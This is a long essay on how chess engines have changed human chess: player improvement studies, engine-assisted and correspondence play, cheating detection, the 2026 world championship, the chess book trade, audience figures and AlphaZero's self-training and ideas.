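The third game of the 2026 match between Sindarov and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, shows how much memory is worth. Gukesh, playing Black, chose the Berlin Defence. UZA's *Sindarov* (2026) reported that Gukesh knew the moves by heart up to his fifteenth. Sindarov told journalists that his own team had studied Gukesh's seventh move less deeply. He spent time on every move and had seven seconds left for the last one before the time control. He had thought his position was very good, then realised that it was completely equal and that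 he was nearly out of time, and he nearly made a mistake. The game was drawn after 60 moves. The moves Gukesh had memorised gave him a sound position and a large lead on the clock, but they covered only a quarter of the game.

Until about 2020, a grandmaster could reasonably doubt an engine, especially in blocked positions where plans take many moves to work. The economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) write in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* that the next generation of engines removed nearly all of that doubt, and that players moved from questioning a recommendation to understanding it. This makes a top player's study resemble Nunn's work on Thompson's tables.

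### Have the players become better?

Cold War trade restrictions created a natural experiment on whether machines improve human play. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get hold of one until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, followed about 20,000 players from both regions through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and the lead disappeared after 1989, as expected if the computers helped. Access to computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average, or roughly 0.016 points a game against a previously equal opponent.

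That small gain is probably an underestimate for people who used the machines, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew only whether players lived in a region where computers were on sale. The gain went mainly to players weaker than the best computer of the time. Players in countries with few tournaments also gained more, which suggests the computers were replacing opponents they could not find nearby. Western players also entered fewer tournaments once they had computers.

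These players' ratings rose, but they were less able to take advantage of their opponents' mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka studied games between Western and Soviet players and counted as blunders the moves that lost the most ground by an engine's measure, roughly the worst tenth. An opponent's blunder raised any player's chance of winning, but it did so by less for players with access to computers. This is probably because machines don't get tired or lose concentration, so people who practised against them had less experience of noticing when an opponent had. Other differences between East and West could have contributed. One of the study's checks is also weaker than it looks. People usually played White against the early machines, so they should have improved more with White. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

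The early machines were mostly sparring partners, and many were weaker than a master. To see what happened once engines became closer to authorities on the best move, researchers have compared human moves with an engine's choice. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) does this for games by world champions and their opponents, using more than 1.6 million moves from 125 years of play, as summarised in Scimex's *Chess players 'peak' in their mid-thirties*. Players improved sharply until their early twenties and peaked at about 35, and over the decades the whole curve of performance by age moved towards younger ages.

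Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the change more to cohorts (when players were born) than to periods (when they played). If engines merely supplied better moves, players of every age should have improved in the same years. A cohort effect fits better with the idea that people learn something lasting when they grow up with good training. Stafford, looking at the same data by year of birth, sees faster improvement among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to be learning when strong programs reached ordinary homes. The distinction between cohorts and periods is uncertain because a player's birth year plus age equals the calendar year, so no data set can separate the three without a further assumption.

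Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The moves came from games played by each year's top twenty players, top twenty under 20 and top twenty over 65, including their opponents' moves. The best players improved steadily over the whole period. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when cheap computers, game databases and the internet arrived at about the same time. The record for the youngest grandmaster also fell, from about 15 years and 4 months in 1991 to 12 years and 7 months in 2002, and has since dropped only to 12 years and 4 months. The top players' accuracy correlated with the strength of the best engine at 0.75, but two things that both rise for 36 years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Bilalić and colleagues expected another jump after neural-network engines appeared in the late 2010s but did not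 find one.

Studies that judge moves by the engine's choices overrate players who have memorised those choices. Bilalić and colleagues leave out the first ten moves of each game for this reason. That may have been enough in 1985, but Gukesh's preparation in Geneva ran to move fifteen.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove measure improvement by counting draws instead of analysing moves. Among 3.9 million classical games between players rated at least 1500, about 24% ended in draws before the Covid pandemic and about 28% afterwards, up to late 2023. Ratings hardly changed, but Elo ratings are relative, so they wouldn't rise if everyone improved equally. The draw rate can show such an improvement because stronger players draw more often. By this measure, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled a player rated 2144 before it, and a 1700 resembled a 1906. Pairs of players who met both before and after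 the pandemic, with the same colours, also drew more often, so the increase does not come from a change in who was playing.

The most likely cause is the September 2020 release of Stockfish, which was the first to use a neural network and was about 130 points stronger than the previous version. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove have no record of who used it, and they cannot separate its effect from everything else that changed during the lockdowns. Players might also draw more because they have memorised more safe openings. Together, the studies make it very likely that machines helped people play better, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from understanding and how much from recall.

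### When both sides may use an engine

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people and engines play together. In 1998, in León, Spain, he played a match against Veselin Topalov with a computer beside each of them, a format he called advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match a month earlier. Both players could now check their tactics with the computers, so Kasparov's advantage in calculation disappeared.

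In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and what to do when the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good procedure could beat a strong player with a worse one, and people have often cited these "centaur" teams as a model for working with AI. But such a team can beat an engine playing alone only if the engine has weaknesses that a person can spot, and engines were coming to have fewer of them.

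Correspondence chess shows how hard it is to win when both players can use engines. Players have days for each move, and their federation's rules allow engines. The final of the 33rd world championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and nobody won a game on the board. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of them because the former champion A. S. Dronov died during the event. Ten players shared the title. The totals fit a 17-player round robin of 136 games, so six of Dronov's opponents must already have drawn with him when he died, and they finished half a point behind the ten who had not.

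These players had accepted the ride in Suits's helicopter, and the competition more or less vanished. They did not necessarily waste their time, since people who analyse a position for weeks may learn a great deal about it, and presumably most of the 17 knew what kind of result to expect when they entered. But they could not use what they understood to beat anyone. Correspondence chess organisers have since tried to revive the contest with a rule for "favoured" draws, which distinguishes draws in which one player is left with, say, a rook against a knight. Readers commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* disagreed about whether the rule would do anything except make games longer.

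### Analysis afterwards, and suspicion during the game

Opponents used to stay at the board after a game and go through it together, sometimes for hours. Each explained what they had planned and feared, and onlookers joined in. Now an engine can show in seconds who was right, and many players go straight to one. The decline of this custom is hard to measure, and the evidence for it is mostly what players remember. If they are right, the loss fits Gaessler and Piezunka's result. An engine can show that a move was a mistake, but only the opponent can say that they missed it because they were worried about something else. Players still share a little of this at championship press conferences. Sindarov, for example, admitted after the third game that he had misjudged his position.

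Engines have also made cheating easy. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle. He was 58, and his rating had been climbing towards 2700 for years. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) banned him for six years.

Investigators can fairly easily detect a player who follows an engine throughout a game by comparing the moves with the engine's and estimating how often a player of that rating would normally find them. Occasional help is much harder to detect. Suppose a strong player picks the engine's first choice 55% of the time after the opening. Over 30 moves, that player would match the engine 16.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 2.7. Getting two moves from an engine would add at most two matches, which is well within normal variation. Researchers have begun to measure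 how much such help matters, for instance in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). Carlsen has said that one or two hints in a match would make him almost unbeatable, and that a hint would not even have to name a move. A warning that there was something to find would be enough for him because he could then find it, whereas a beginner could not use the same warning.

Suspicion of cheating can do harm even without proof. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board. FIDE found no proof that he had, and it fined Carlsen for withdrawing. People can now wonder whether any unexpectedly good move by a human player came from an engine, which must spoil some of the pleasure of finding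 one.

### Carlsen gives up the title

A great player losing interest because engines already have the answers would be evidence against the value of understanding, and Carlsen is the closest example in chess. He won the world title in 2013 and defended it four times. All twelve classical games of his 2018 match against Fabiano Caruana were draws. In July 2022 he announced that he would not defend the title again, because he was not motivated to play another match and had little to gain from one. He has often complained about how much opening preparation classical chess requires.

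But he kept playing, and put his energy into a version of chess that removes most of the preparation. In Freestyle chess, also known as Fischer Random or Chess960, a random draw arranges the pieces behind the pawns. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements. The queen then has 6 free squares, and the two knights have 10 possible pairs of squares. The king must stand between the rooks, so only one arrangement fits the last three squares. That gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to keep useful files on, and the players learn theirs shortly before the game.

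Carlsen had twice failed to win a world title in this format, losing matches to Wesley So in 2019 and Ian Nepomniachtchi in 2022 (ChessBase, *Carlsen's 21st official world title*). In 2026 he beat Caruana 2.5–1.5 at Weissenhaus in Germany to win what FIDE (2026) recognises as its first official Freestyle championship. He won the deciding third game from a completely lost position.

Engines probably explain part of this, but there are other explanations. Carlsen had held the title for nine years and had few new opponents to look forward to. Bobby Fischer launched the randomised game in 1996, before Deep Blue's victory, because he already thought that memorised openings were ruining chess. And in 2019 Carlsen called the self-taught program AlphaZero his hero and credited it with changing his style, in a remark that Bilalić and colleagues quote. He wanted to escape learning moves that an engine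 had found, but still work out unfamiliar positions against another person, where an engine's knowledge helps neither player during the game.

### Gukesh and the match of 2026

People who believe players should learn to think before consulting an engine often cite Gukesh's early training. His coach, the grandmaster Vishnu Prasanna, kept him away from engines until his rating was around 2500, the level of a grandmaster. They analysed positions themselves, and Gukesh had to reach his own verdicts and defend them. In December 2024, at 18, he became the youngest undisputed world champion by beating Ding Liren of China. The last game was heading for a draw until Ding offered an exchange of rooks that lost at once, and Gukesh saw it. In Gaessler and Piezunka's study, players with chess computers were slightly worse at taking advantage of such mistakes.

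Gukesh's story is weak evidence, because we cannot know how he would have turned out had he used engines from the age of eight, and people tell the story because he won. Prasanna only delayed Gukesh's use of engines, and Gukesh's later preparation has been as computerised as anyone's. The case is therefore about the order in which a young player should learn things. Other young players who used engines early have also reached the top.

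His results since winning the title don't support the argument either. In 2025 he finished eighth at the Sinquefield Cup, a leading American tournament. In 2026 he tied for last place in Prague and came last in Norway and in Chennai, where he didn't win a game. Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) lists these results, along with a much better score of 8.5 out of 11 for India at the Olympiad, where he played on the fourth board. Neither his good year nor his bad one proves whether training without engines works.

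Gukesh began his title defence on 24 November 2026 in Cologny, near Geneva, over 14 classical games. His challenger, Sindarov, had qualified by winning the Candidates Tournament. Both men were 20, making it the youngest championship match ever, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Match* (2026). The first four games were drawn. In the fifth, Gukesh made the first serious mistake of the match by offering a trade of queens that led to a lost rook ending, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026). Sindarov won the sixth in 25 moves after giving up a rook for a minor piece on move 13 (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 6*, 2026). After four more draws, Sindarov led 6–4.

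Gukesh won the eleventh game with Black after 68 moves. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 11* (2026) reported that the rook ending was objectively a draw but difficult to defend in practice, and Sindarov eventually went wrong. An engine would have held it easily. As he had against Ding, Gukesh kept posing problems for his opponent in a position that the engine evaluated as equal.

Sindarov won the twelfth game, on 8 December. Both players repeated the opening of the tenth, a Petrov Defence, until Sindarov changed the move order and put a bishop on a square that Gukesh had deliberately denied him in that game. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 12* (2026) describes Gukesh answering quickly, as though he knew the ideas, and Sindarov then making quiet waiting moves while Gukesh looked for a way to attack. IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reported that the position was still equal when Gukesh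 ran short of time. He began moving his king to the other side of the board, and by his 26th move this plan had lost him the game. Sindarov, who turned 21 that day, finished the game with a queen sacrifice on move 33. He then led 7–5 and needed one draw from the last two games to take the title.

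## Why chess books are still written and read

Most people who study chess have no assistants to help them prepare and no files of analysis to memorise. They used to learn from clubs and books, and now anyone with a phone can get a nearly perfect evaluation of any position for free. Publishers have kept producing chess books since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which suggests that readers want more than the best move.

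Chess books are still being published. In 2024 three of the best-known English-language chess publishers, New In Chess, Quality Chess and Everyman Chess, merged under one owner, the grandmaster Jacob Aagaard. New In Chess says the group aims to publish up to 50 new titles a year and has nearly 1,000 printed books in its catalogue. The journalist Tarjei Svensen, writing as TarjeiJS in *Chess Print Publishers Merge To Create Independent Powerhouse, Chess.com Gains Digital Rights*, credited Everyman with about 500 of them and the other two with more than 200 each. There seems to be no public count of new chess books by year, but a notice from Aagaard (2025) listed ten due in the four weeks from 12 February, so the target is not implausible.

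Chess books bring in little money. The publisher Everyman took in about £550,000 in 2020, or roughly £1,100 for each title on its list, according to Play Magnus Group, the online chess company that bought it the next year. The magazine New In Chess earned more than three times as much that year, €2 million, according to Flashes & Flames' *Chess magazine sold*. It isn't clear that engines are to blame, because chess books could sell slowly long before engines existed. The chess historian Edward Winter notes in *Chess Book Sales* that publishers rarely release numbers, but he gives one early example. The English master Joseph Blackburne printed 3,001 copies of his best games in 1899 and took fifteen years to sell 2,900.

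Much of the chess book trade has moved online. Play Magnus Group, which Magnus Carlsen co-founded, bought New In Chess and Everyman in 2021 and turned many of their books into courses on its site Chessable. A Chessable course shows learners a line of moves and tests them on it at lengthening intervals. Chess.com, the largest playing site, bought the group in December 2022, decided that it knew too little about print, and let the paper books go to Aagaard while Chessable kept the digital rights. Play Magnus Group (2022) had reported bookings of $4.8 million across all its businesses for the third quarter of that year, about seven times what Everyman earned in all of 2020. Those bookings were 21% lower than a year earlier, though course sales were improving. The same text now often appears in several forms, and New In Chess (2025) offers its books in paperback, in hardback, on Kindle, on Chessable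 and in two chess apps.

### The square of the pawn

A simple ending shows what readers get from a book that they can't get from an evaluation. White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a4, and Black has only a king, on f4. A tablebase lists this position as a win if White moves first and a draw if Black does. It also shows that White wins only by pushing the pawn to a5 and that Black draws only by moving the king to e4 or e5.

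A beginner's book explains all of this with one rule, based on an imaginary square. One side runs from the pawn to the end of the board, here from a4 to a8, and the opposite side, nearer the black king, runs from e4 to e8. If the black king is inside the square or can step into it on Black's turn, it catches the pawn. Otherwise the pawn becomes a queen. From f4 the king can step onto the edge of the square at e4 or e5. But if White moves first, the pawn reaches a5 and the square shrinks to one with corners at a5 and d8, which the king can't enter in one move.

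The rule works because it is a way of counting moves. The pawn needs four moves to reach a8, and the king needs five because it has five files to cross, one square at a time. If White moves first, the pawn becomes a queen on White's fourth move, and the king cannot reach a8 on Black's fourth move to capture it. If Black moves first, the king captures the new queen on Black's fifth move.

With the white king on h1 and the pawn on a4, the black king has eleven squares from which it draws if Black moves first and loses if White does. The tablebase holds 22 entries for these positions. The rule of the square covers them all, along with pawns on other files and ranks. Someone who knows why the rule works can also predict where it will fail. A pawn on its starting square can advance two squares, so it counts as one square further forward. A piece in the black king's way slows it down, and the white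 king may be close enough to escort the pawn.

The Czechoslovak grandmaster Richard Réti built a famous puzzle on the square rule in 1921. White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. By the rule, the white king is two moves too slow to catch the black pawn, and Black seems certain to win. But White moves the king down the diagonal to g7, f6 and e5, and every step brings it closer to both pawns. Black can't stop it from both catching the black pawn and supporting its own, so the game is a draw. A reader who has never learned the rule sees nothing surprising in this, because the tablebase lists the position as a draw like any other.

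### Writing with an engine on the desk

Few parts of chess reduce to a rule as simple as the rule of the square. In a crowded position an author has to decide which features matter, and engines make that easier in some ways and harder in others. In *Sadler on Books (2023#4)*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2023) passes on a complaint by his fellow grandmaster Michael Adams that engine analysis is often not very useful, yet an author can't ignore it. An author wants a general idea that readers can use in their own games, but the engine keeps finding exceptions to it. Understanding why one exception works can take hours, and the explanation may only confuse readers.

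Sadler recommends *Rock Solid Chess*, by Sergei Tiviakov and Yulia Gökbulut, for its chapter on this problem. Tiviakov goes through positions in which an engine improved on human play and tells the reader which discoveries to learn from and which to ignore. In his game against Gilberto Milos at the 2014 Olympiad, Milos, playing Black, had weakened his position by pushing the pawns in front of his king. The engine still rated Black's position as better, because Black could hold it with precise defence at every move. Tiviakov preferred White, whose moves were much easier to find, and he won. A reader with an engine could have got the same evaluation, but would have needed Tiviakov's advice to disregard it.

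Engines have also made chess books far more accurate. In 2014 Graham Burgess, who co-founded the chess publisher Gambit in 1997, described how his work had changed. When he began his first book in 1989, he analysed without a computer, kept his notes and photocopies in a lever-arch file, and could proofread only by playing through every move on a board. By the late 1990s he was feeding each manuscript into a database program that accepts only legal moves, which exposed most misprints, and then leaving an engine to check the analysis overnight.

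That check begins at the end of each variation and works backwards. Suppose an author claims that White wins after a sequence of ten moves by each side. An engine starting from the first move would have to look 20 half-moves ahead to reach the final position. If it starts from the final position instead, it can store its evaluation, step back a move and build on what it has stored. A tablebase program also works backwards, but the engine's evaluations are still estimates. Burgess expected to find a few small errors in each book, but he often found major ones, even in very careful work.

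Older chess books were written without engines to check them. SayChess' *Is Chess Culture Important for Improving at Chess?* reports an argument that the international master Christof Sielecki started over whether players should ignore everything written before 2000. The post's author, who has republished José Raúl Capablanca's 1921 classic *Chess Fundamentals*, concedes that the newest engine-checked books ought to be the best. He still likes finding an exclamation mark beside a move that engines now rate as a mistake, because it shows how strong players used to think.

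Sielecki has the better case on opening analysis and on any verdict that depends on exact moves. Kling and Horwitz were wrong about two bishops against a knight, so their analysis of that ending may be of historical interest but will mislead a player who trusts it. But the square rule is still true, as is much of what a beginner needs to know. The books that sell fit this division. In November 2025, Winter found Levy Rozman's *How to Win at Chess* (2023) at the top of Amazon's chess list and four titles by the late Jeremy Silman, a popular teacher of club players, in the top 20, but relatively few books on openings and few by or about the strongest active players. Burgess complained that some opening books of more than 500 pages should have been databases, and thought a modern author was most useful when cutting the material down to what a typical reader needs.

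### How many people play

Interest in chess is hard to measure because the published figures are unreliable. In *How Many People Play Chess?*, Winter concludes that "nobody knows, even roughly, how many people play chess", and he traces how one figure changed meaning. In 1953 two authors wrote that American homes contained 30 million chess and checkers sets. By 1985 a columnist was giving 30 million as the number of American players, and in 2006 the national federation used the same figure for children alone.

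Counts from playing sites are firmer, though people often misread them. Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, according to Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*. Most of those accounts must be idle or duplicates. *The Board Report* (2026), Chess.com's quarterly summary, gives 9.7 million daily users for the first three months of 2026, when the total was about 250 million, so roughly one account in 25 was in use on a given day. *State of Chess* (2026) reports that people played 23,035,551 games on the site on 17 February, not counting games against programs. Since each game has two players, that is nearly five games per user that day. In the United States, the number of active players rose from 4 million to 6.4 million in the year to 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Chess is young and hip now* (2026).

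Population surveys show less dramatic growth. World Chess' *Rise of online chess platforms sees a 41% decline* reports that 13% of people in the UK had played in the past year, unchanged in ten years, while club membership fell by 41%. In Germany the share rose from 19.9% in 2012 to 23.3%, according to Chess Arena's *Popularity of chess in Germany grows by 17% in 10 years*. Some of the online growth must therefore come from people who used to play in person rather than from new players.

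These figures are good evidence that people still want to play a game that machines play better, but much weaker evidence that they want to understand it. Viswanathan Anand, the former world champion and now deputy president of FIDE, told Averre that hardly any of the newer fans buy books and that many have never been in a club. Most, he said, play a couple of games a day on their phones and perhaps look at the news. ChessTech's *Survey leads to mixed conclusions* (2022) reports that a survey of 2,057 players, mostly in Poland, found that fans read less than people had thought. Play Magnus Group, which helped run the survey, sold both books and online courses, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline of reading.

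### Whom they watch

Engines play better chess than people, but more viewers watch people play. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* counted about 229,000 users over 24 days for the first stage of the leading engine tournament in 2017, and claimed that interest rivalled that in top human events. The human world championship peaked at 613,000 simultaneous viewers in 2021 and 572,000 in 2023, according to Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024).

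The two counts measure different things but can still be compared. Even if all 229,000 engine fans had watched at once, which never happens with an audience spread over 24 days, they would have made up only 37% of the 2021 audience. The human match benefited from the 2020 boom and a much larger publicity budget, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

But the human games people watch are not always good ones. PogChamps, a tournament for internet celebrities who were mostly beginners, reached 370,000 viewers at its third edition in early 2021, Inven Global reported. The 2024 Candidates Tournament, which chose the challenger for the world title, peaked at 215,000, according to Stream Hatchet. Like Häggström, viewers seem to care a lot about who is playing and what the players stand to lose. That is a reason for human chess to survive, but people can care about these things without understanding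 much about the moves.

FIDE's president, Timur Turlov, told Averre that casual viewers can't follow the drama in a grandmaster's mind and that technology could help them see it. At the 2026 match, the official broadcast included a program that predicted moves, estimates of each side's winning chances and graphics showing how the players used their time, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). FIDE also hired the grandmasters Peter Svidler, Peter Leko and Maurice Ashley to talk viewers through the games. The on-screen evaluation shows who stands better, and the commentators are there because viewers also want to know why and what the player is afraid of.

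### What caused the boom

Strong engines were on sale for years before the chess boom of 2020, and sales of chess books and sets were flat or falling during that time, according to The NPD Group's *Sales Spikes for Chess Books and Sets* (2020). So engines did not drive people away in 1997, nor did they cause the boom, which began with the pandemic. People had already watched more than 41.2 million hours of chess on Twitch between March and August 2020, according to Front Office Sports' *Chess' Twitch Success*, before Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, its series about a fictional chess prodigy, on 23 October.

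In the three weeks after the series came out, sales of chess sets in the United States rose by 87% and sales of chess books by 603%, according to The NPD Group. Buyers mostly wanted beginners' books, and two of the four titles NPD names, by Bobby Fischer and Capablanca, are older than any useful chess engine. In Canada, the novel the series is based on, which does not teach chess, sold about 90 times as many copies as before, according to BookNet Canada's *Checkmate*.

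Something similar had happened without computers. Winter quotes an account that the paperback of *Bobby Fischer Teaches Chess* (1966) sold about 10,000 copies before Fischer's 1972 match with Boris Spassky, and several hundred thousand in 1972 alone. Sales on this scale reflect television coverage and are probably poor evidence of how many people worked through the exercises. Computers did help less visibly, since playing sites rely on them to pair opponents, catch cheats and supply practice partners at any hour.

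In June 2024, YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,105 American adults, of whom 21% played chess at least occasionally but only 4% regularly. When asked what interested them about the game, with several answers allowed, 73% of the players chose the mental challenge, 52% the competition, 41% social connections and 32% the game's history and culture. Only about 215 people answered this question, so each figure could be off by about seven points, but the lead of the mental challenge is too large to be explained by sampling error.

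This fits Nguyen's idea of striving play fairly well, but it is weaker evidence about the value of understanding. A person can enjoy the struggle of chess for years without learning why they keep losing the same endgame, and the survey did not include understanding or improvement among its possible answers.

### The unread shelf

Some players think chess books do almost nothing for playing strength. In *Chess Books Are Mostly Useless*, a blogger who writes as Saulimedes says he owns about thirty, has finished perhaps five and improved from none of them. He argues that chess is a skill, and that people acquire skills through practice and feedback. A reader who follows a chapter on the French Defence feels they have learned something, but remembers almost none of it when they play. He recommends solving thousands of tactical puzzles, playing games, analysing one's own losses, and drilling endings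 until they are automatic. He thinks people keep buying chess books out of tradition and nostalgia, and because a full shelf looks impressive.

Younger players have often learned without books. Eric Rosen, an international master who coaches online, says in KBIA's *On Chess* that he can't name the last chess book he read to the end. He learned from videos, lessons over video calls and tens of thousands of online games. He still thinks the classics are worth having because they offer guidance that is hard to find elsewhere, and he mentions the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky.

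Saulimedes relies on his own experience and on what other players have told him. Better evidence would be hard to gather, because keen players both buy more books and practise more, so a link between books and ratings wouldn't show whether the books or the practice improved their play. He is surely right that reading about the square of the pawn is not enough. A player with ten seconds left needs to see the square without thinking, and that comes from practice. But his alternatives depend on explanation more than he admits. Someone had to choose which endings are worth drilling, and a player who has drilled fifty pawn races without being taught the rule will probably work it out.

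He also describes reading the great players of the past as a kind of communion, which he values even though he says it won't win anybody a game. ChessBase quotes Carlsen, who doesn't need a magazine to improve his rating, as saying that he always looked forward to other grandmasters' notes on their games in New In Chess. His company was buying the magazine when he said this.

When it bought the publisher New In Chess, Play Magnus Group (2021) named two of its best-sellers, *Game Changer*, about the program AlphaZero, and *100 Endgames You Must Know*. The second is a textbook, and its sales are harder to explain by nostalgia or television. Some buyers will have left it unread, but it is an odd thing to buy as a souvenir. Free websites give the perfect result and the best move in nearly every position of the kind it teaches, so the only reason to choose the book over them is to learn the endings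 well enough to play them without help.

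## 2017 to 2025: what people learned from programs that taught themselves

*Game Changer* (2019), by the strong English players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, is the other best-seller that Play Magnus Group named. It is about AlphaZero, a chess program that the Google company DeepMind presented in December 2017. Programmers had given earlier engines their chess knowledge, such as the values of the pieces, and relied on fast search for the rest. AlphaZero started with only the rules and was given no human games, so any good ideas in its play that masters had missed can't have come from people. That makes it a good test of whether people can learn something new from a machine about a game they have studied for centuries.

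### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what to play, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). The search follows the likelier moves first, applies the network to the positions it reaches, and spends more time on moves that turn out well. This usually gives better move probabilities than the first guess.

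At the start the adjustable values are random and the program plays nonsense against itself. Each finished game then provides two corrections. The network's move probabilities, p, should have been closer to the search's, π, and its forecast should have been closer to the actual result, z, which is 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The sum runs over the possible moves, and another small term keeps the adjustable values from growing too large. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who lost, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. A forecast of −0.8 would have given only 0.04. The improved network makes the search better and plays the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. McGrath and colleagues ran this cycle for a million training steps of 4,096 positions each.

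DeepMind explained this formula at length in its first paper. A writer in New In Chess thought the explanation left chess players "just as wise as non-chess players reading chess notation". The results were easier to appreciate. AlphaZero won 27 of 50 games with White in the main line of the Spanish Opening, at a time when nobody was causing Magnus Carlsen serious problems in that line.

### Purpose, or the look of it

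Sadler and Regan argue that people can learn more from AlphaZero's games than from those of older engines. In a passage John Watson quotes in his US Chess review (2022), they say people rarely get general lessons from the "calculation-heavy" play of a traditional engine, whereas AlphaZero's "sense of purpose and direction" is palpable.

The training plausibly explains this. An older engine added up features its programmers had chosen and expressed the total in pawns. AlphaZero's network learned from whole games to forecast results, so its forecast can take account of a badly placed enemy bishop long before any search finds a way to exploit it. The program will give up a pawn to keep that bishop out of play, and to a human reader the next twenty moves look like a plan, although nothing in the training formula refers to plans. One of DeepMind's engineers described AlphaGo, the Go program that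 came before AlphaZero, as "really a very, very simple program", and Dean (2026) basically agrees in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. But a student can remember a plan and try it in another game, whatever produced it.

The idea players most often credit to AlphaZero is advancing the rook's pawn, usually White's h-pawn, to h6. From there it guards g7, next to Black's castled king, so a white queen that reaches g7 will often give mate. The pawn can also shut in the bishop that Black likes to keep on that side. Masters already attacked with the h-pawn before AlphaZero. Watson suggests that in one opening, the Grünfeld Defence, the main change engines brought was pushing the pawn all the way to h6.

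In *AlphaZero Ideas* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that a queen in the corner on a1 is sometimes better placed than it looks, and that openings popular a century ago, such as the Queen's Gambit, are good after all. He admits that people could dispute whether the point about openings is new.

### Did the ideas spread?

The timing suggests that top players learned from programs that taught themselves. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and in 2018 volunteers released Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that also taught itself. According to Doknjas, in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess*, one line against the Grünfeld Defence became much more popular from 2019, just as leading players began using such engines. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), which Olle Häggström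 co-wrote, also mentions an increase in h-pawn advances among top players but calls the evidence anecdotal.

The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's sudden arrival as a natural experiment. In the summary that Cowen reproduces, they conclude that Carlsen, who has reached the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted its ideas, and that other players may have too. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites their study for the claim that professional players changed their style, which is broader than the conclusion in that summary.

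Carlsen, who credited AlphaZero with changing his style, went 125 classical games without a loss from July 2018 to October 2020. He won 42 of them and often gave up material for long-term pressure. But when Bilalić and colleagues compared his moves with an engine's, his accuracy in those years was slightly below its 2012–13 peak. This measure may miss part of the gain, since a sacrifice that an engine scores slightly lower can still be very hard for a human opponent to answer. Cowen thinks AlphaZero's contribution was real but small, well below the internet's success in finding talented players and below ordinary endgame study, though he doesn't measure any of these effects.

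### Watson's doubts

Sadler's *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement* (2022) proposes seven ways of training with engines. In one, the player faces Leela with its search switched off, so the network chooses each move from a single evaluation of the position. Leela scored over 20% against Sadler this way in 101 rapid games. By the Elo formula, a 20% score corresponds to a rating about 240 points below the opponent's, so Leela came fairly close to a strong grandmaster without calculating ahead.

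Watson, an international master, doubts that anyone can put such a program's knowledge into words. He thinks its verdicts depend on dozens of small details, and that changing any one could change the verdict. If he is right, the program can't be the ideal teacher it ought to be now that its knowledge no longer comes mixed with calculation. In one engine game that Sadler annotates, Black lets White trap the queen and gets only a rook and two pawns for it, but holds the draw. Sadler spends more than a column weighing one position from that game, and two moves later he admits he doesn't fully understand Black's choice.

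Watson does accept that people learn narrower things from engines, such as exact move orders in the opening, typical manoeuvres, and a better sense of how much factors such as mobility matter. Some of this knowledge quickly loses its competitive value. He points out that engines encouraged White to push the h-pawn to h6 but have since shown Black effective defences. Players who had learned only to push the pawn lost their advantage, but those who understood what it does on h6 could still recognise when the defences would fail.

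His doubts come from reading the annotations, and he didn't test anyone. Sadler believes he has a better feel for such manoeuvres but doesn't claim the training improved his results. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere tried to settle the matter by looking inside the network.

### Human chess inside the network

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first looked in the network for chess concepts people already knew. They computed a familiar feature, such as whether the player to move still had both bishops, for each of 100,000 positions from human games. They then tested whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could predict that feature in positions they had held back. If it could, the network held the information in an easily extracted form. They did this for the components of an older Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 features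 of their own, at every layer and at many stages of training.

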